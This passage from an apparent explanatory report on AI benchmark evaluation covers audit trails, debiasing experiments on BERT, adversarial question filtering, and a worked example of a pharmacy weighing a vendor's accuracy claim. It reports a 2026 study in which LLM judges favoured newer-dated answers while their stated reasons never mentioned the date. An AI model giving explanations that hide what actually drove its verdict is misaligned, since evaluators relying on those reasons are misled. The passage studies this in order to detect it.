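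A trail should also record later corrections. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The published hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI defended such changes as normal around a launch, because companies are still settling the model version, harness and grading. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

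Most of the cost of an audit trail is labour. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro included five reviews for each of 286 flagged problems, or 1,430 in total. If each review took half an hour, that would be 715 hours of skilled work. Automation could reduce the cost. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used AI agents to look for hidden requirements and weak grading in 168 benchmarks with more than 30,000 tasks. But OpenAI's agents classified fewer SWE-bench Pro problems as broken than its engineers did, so people still need to check a sample.

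Publishing every detail can also spoil a test, since a model may later learn the problems in training. A company could instead publish its method, error counts and both scores, and let an outside auditor inspect the problems privately, though buyers would then have to trust the auditor.

### Where the remedies fall short

Developers sometimes train a model not to use a known shortcut, which researchers call debiasing. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, examined what models learn instead. They planted two unrelated cues in the training data for each of six tasks, then trained BERT to avoid only one of them. One of their methods, reweighting, gives less weight to training examples that a model could answer from the known cue.

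They measured how often BERT's answers agreed with each cue, where 0.5 means the cue had no influence. These are results before and after reweighting:

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sum of numbers divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 0.98, then 0.50 | 0.69, then nearly 1 | 49.9%, then 49.9% |
| Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 0.92, then 0.47 | 0.73, then 1.00 | 50.2%, then 51.1% |
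| Does a statement with "and" and "or" follow? | 0.85, then 0.49 | 0.64, then 0.90 | 100%, then 99.7% |
| Which list starts with the larger number? | 0.99, then 0.50 | 0.53, then 0.59 | 94.5%, then 94.0% |

BERT stopped using the known cue on all four tasks. On the first two, it switched almost completely to the hidden cue and learned nothing about the task. It also followed the hidden cue more often on the "and"/"or" task, although it could solve that task without any cue. Another method, confidence regularization, usually caused a smaller shift but removed less of the known cue's influence. The results show that a developer can pass a test for one shortcut while making another worse, but not how often this happens today, because the cues were artificial and BERT is an old model. Evidence of successful debiasing should include better results on data from new sources, where hidden cues are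 likely to differ.

Test makers sometimes try to stay ahead of models by keeping only the questions that current models fail. Bowman and George Dahl argued against this practice in 2021. It puts the model used to select the questions at a disadvantage, and it raises the share of questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 200 of 10,000 questions, and a model finds the true answer to 95% of all the questions. The model will fail 490 of the sound questions, and it will also be marked wrong on about 190 of the faulty ones because it gave the true answer. A test made from these failures would contain about 28% faulty questions, compared with 2% in the original, and a perfect model could score no more than about 72%.

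Graders can follow superficial cues too. Many evaluators now use a language model to judge open-ended answers because people are slow and expensive. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers and asked which was better and why. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

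On factual explanations, swapping the date labels shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, in favour of whichever answer had the newer date. The date never appeared in GPT-4o's reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and the date never appeared in its reasons either. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

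The study used 100 pairs from each of two datasets and tested models that have since been replaced. Evaluators can avoid this particular bias by removing the labels, but reading a grader's explanations would not have revealed it. To detect this kind of bias, evaluators have to change irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers or the name of the model, and see whether the verdict changes.

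### Reading a launch claim

Suppose a hospital pharmacy is considering a new model for extracting drug doses. The company that makes it announces that the model "reads clinical letters at expert level" and scored 84% on a public benchmark of 500 questions, compared with 81% for its leading rival. In a footnote, the company says that it used its own harness and took the rival's figure from the rival's announcement.

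The pharmacy can conclude that the model got credit for 420 of the 500 questions in that harness. If the questions are a fair sample, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the model would probably score between 81% and 87% on similar questions. The pharmacy can't conclude that the model beats the rival, because the two were tested in different harnesses. Even in the same harness, the margin of error on the 3-point lead would be nearly 5 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The pharmacy should ask for several runs of both models in one harness, with results for each question.

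To justify a claim that a model performs at "expert level", the vendor needs a human score on the same questions under similar conditions, and evidence that the model uses the letters to answer them. The pharmacy should ask how well the model scores without the letters, on new letters, and on letters in which the dose has been changed. It should also ask for the audit trail, including the model's score on only the benchmark's sound questions.

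None of the answers would show how the model handles the pharmacy's own letters, so the pharmacy runs a trial. The model gets 197 of 246 right, or 80%, and the plausible range for its accuracy is about 75% to 85%. The earlier payoffs were a gain of 1 for a right answer, a loss of 4 for a wrong one and a loss of 0.5 for checking. With those payoffs, checking is better whenever accuracy is below 87.5%, provided it catches every mistake. The whole range is below 87.5%, so the pharmacy can decide to check every dose without a larger trial to measure accuracy more precisely.

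But pharmacists may miss some mistakes. If they catch only 80% of them, using the model with checks is worth

0.8 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.14

per answer at 80% accuracy, compared with 0.3 if they catch them all and 0 if they don't check. At 85% accuracy, checking would be slightly worse than acting on every answer. The pharmacy should therefore measure how many mistakes its pharmacists catch, especially in letters that record a change of dose.
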